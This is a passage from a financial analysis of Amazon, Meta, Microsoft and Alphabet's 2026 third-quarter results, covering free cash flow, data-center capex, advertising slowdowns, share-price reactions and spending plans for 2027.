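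*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow for the 12 months to September was negative $42.4 billion, down from positive $14.8 billion a year earlier. The first half of 2026 accounts for $24.9 billion of that outflow. The other $17.5 billion is the net outflow for the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 combined. The holiday quarter normally brings in a lot of cash, so free cash flow in the third quarter must have been much worse than negative $17.5 billion.

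How much worse Amazon's free cash flow was depends on the holiday quarter, which probably supplied most of the $18.4 billion for the last nine months of 2025. If so, free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was about negative $30–35 billion. That also supports the estimate of $76–77 billion for Amazon's capex, because operating cash flow would then have been around $42–47 billion, close to the second quarter's $45.4 billion. If a large part of Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion had been finance leases, operating cash flow would have had to fall sharply to produce the same free cash flow.

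Meta's shortfall was much smaller, at $2.1 billion, but it was about to grow. Meta expected fourth-quarter revenue of $73–76 billion, and the capex needed to meet its forecast would equal 65–81% of that, up from 54% in the third quarter. Meta ended September with $82.4 billion of cash and marketable securities and $83.7 billion of debt. It also announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it could sell to raise money without diluting voting control, though it had no specific plans to do so.

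Microsoft again had positive free cash flow: its operations brought in $58 billion and it paid $39.4 billion for property and equipment, leaving $18.6 billion. Hood still expected free cash flow to be positive for fiscal 2027 as a whole. But she said Microsoft would seek additional financing when it thought the time was right, which suggests that even the company with the most spare cash was preparing to borrow.

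The four companies' combined free cash flow was roughly negative $23–28 billion in the third quarter, down from about positive $7 billion in the second. Over 12 months it was still positive, at $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier by Fitzgerald's count. Microsoft produced $59.9 billion of the $62.4 billion, so Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had spent almost all the cash their businesses brought in.

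### Slower advertising and falling share prices

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on October 29, the worst day in their history, and the company lost about $500 billion in market value. Amazon's fell roughly 7% that evening after its results. Meta's had dropped the week before, when it reported its negative free cash flow. Microsoft's rose 2.5–4% in the evening after its results but gave up the gain the next day.

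In April, share prices had roughly followed the balance between cloud growth and unexpected spending. By that pattern, Alphabet's shares should have risen in October, because Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled and the spending forecast had not changed. The bad news was in advertising, which supplies much of the cash for the data centers.

Google Search revenue rose 12% to $63.4 billion, after growth of 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. Analysts had expected 15%. The shortfall was only about $1.7 billion, so investors were probably reacting to what it might mean for later years. If chatbots are taking searches from Google, Alphabet's largest source of profit could shrink while its depreciation is rising fast.

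*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the number of clicks on Google's ads rose 8%, compared with 11% over the first nine months, and that the price per click rose 4%. The slower growth in clicks could reflect a loss of searches to chatbots or a weaker advertising market. Other companies' results give some support to the second explanation. Meta's ad revenue grew 26%, down from 33% in the first quarter (about 29% at constant exchange rates), and Amazon's advertising revenue grew 12%, less than analysts had expected. But Meta said a better economy than a year earlier had helped raise its ad prices by 14%, which is hard to reconcile with a general slump.

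Amazon's retail business added to the disappointment. The company forecast operating profit for the holiday quarter below analysts' estimates, and Fortune described Amazon's businesses outside the cloud as weakening. Amazon needs those businesses to help pay for its data centers.

Jassy answered on the earnings call that Amazon could not choose when to spend. He said it might be more convenient to spread the capex over 25 years, but the "once in a lifetime opportunity" was happening now. He believed AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its revenue. He also believed its revenue could reach $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. From the annual rate of $150 billion in early 2026, reaching $1 trillion would take growth of about 21% a year over ten years, or 46% a year over five.

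Jassy also told analysts, "We can fund this plan." That is believable, because Amazon had ample cash at midyear and had borrowed easily. But it is a much weaker claim than saying the data centers will earn a good return, which depends on the growth he predicted. He said customers who spend more on AI also buy more of AWS's ordinary storage, computing and networking, which can be checked in later results. If he is right, AI equipment earns more than AI revenue alone suggests.

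### Commitments and plans for 2027

None of the four companies gave a figure for 2027, but three said spending would keep rising. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet still expected a significant increase. Microsoft discussed only its fiscal year, and Hood expected capex growth to accelerate in the first half of 2027 because of CPUs, GPUs, higher memory and storage costs, and the delayed capacity from other companies. Meta was still working on its budget and planned to give more specific guidance with its fourth-quarter results.

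Alphabet had the largest disclosed obligations behind its statement. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. The total of $1.08 trillion is more than five times its expected capex for 2026, but some of it runs past 2031, and some is for things that are not capex, such as inventory and energy.

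Alphabet's new commitments slowed in the third quarter. If the $924 billion covers the same items as the $811 billion that Alphabet reported in June, the total rose by $113 billion, compared with $479 billion in the second quarter. The third-quarter increase was still more than twice Alphabet's capex for the quarter.

Microsoft's backlog of signed revenue was $677 billion in its *FY27 Q1* results, compared with $678 billion three months earlier, despite one large new Azure commitment. Some of the contracts are firm, though. Herrera reported that, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, Anthropic has committed to buying at least $44.9 billion of Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages nearly $7 billion a year, provided that Anthropic can pay.

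Meta's need for equipment in 2027 depends partly on Muse, its new personal AI agent. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in its first month and a half, and about a quarter of them used it on a given day. Zuckerberg called Muse very compute-intensive to run, but Meta expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. With a tenfold gain, the computing that served about 2.5 million daily users in October could serve 25 million a year later. Meta has billions of users, so use of Muse could easily grow by more than that and still require more servers.

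Fitzgerald thought the four companies would probably spend $1 trillion together in 2027. That would be 35–39% more than their 2026 forecasts, a much slower rise than the 76–80% they expected for 2026. Spending at the fourth-quarter pace for a full year would already come to $844–924 billion of that.
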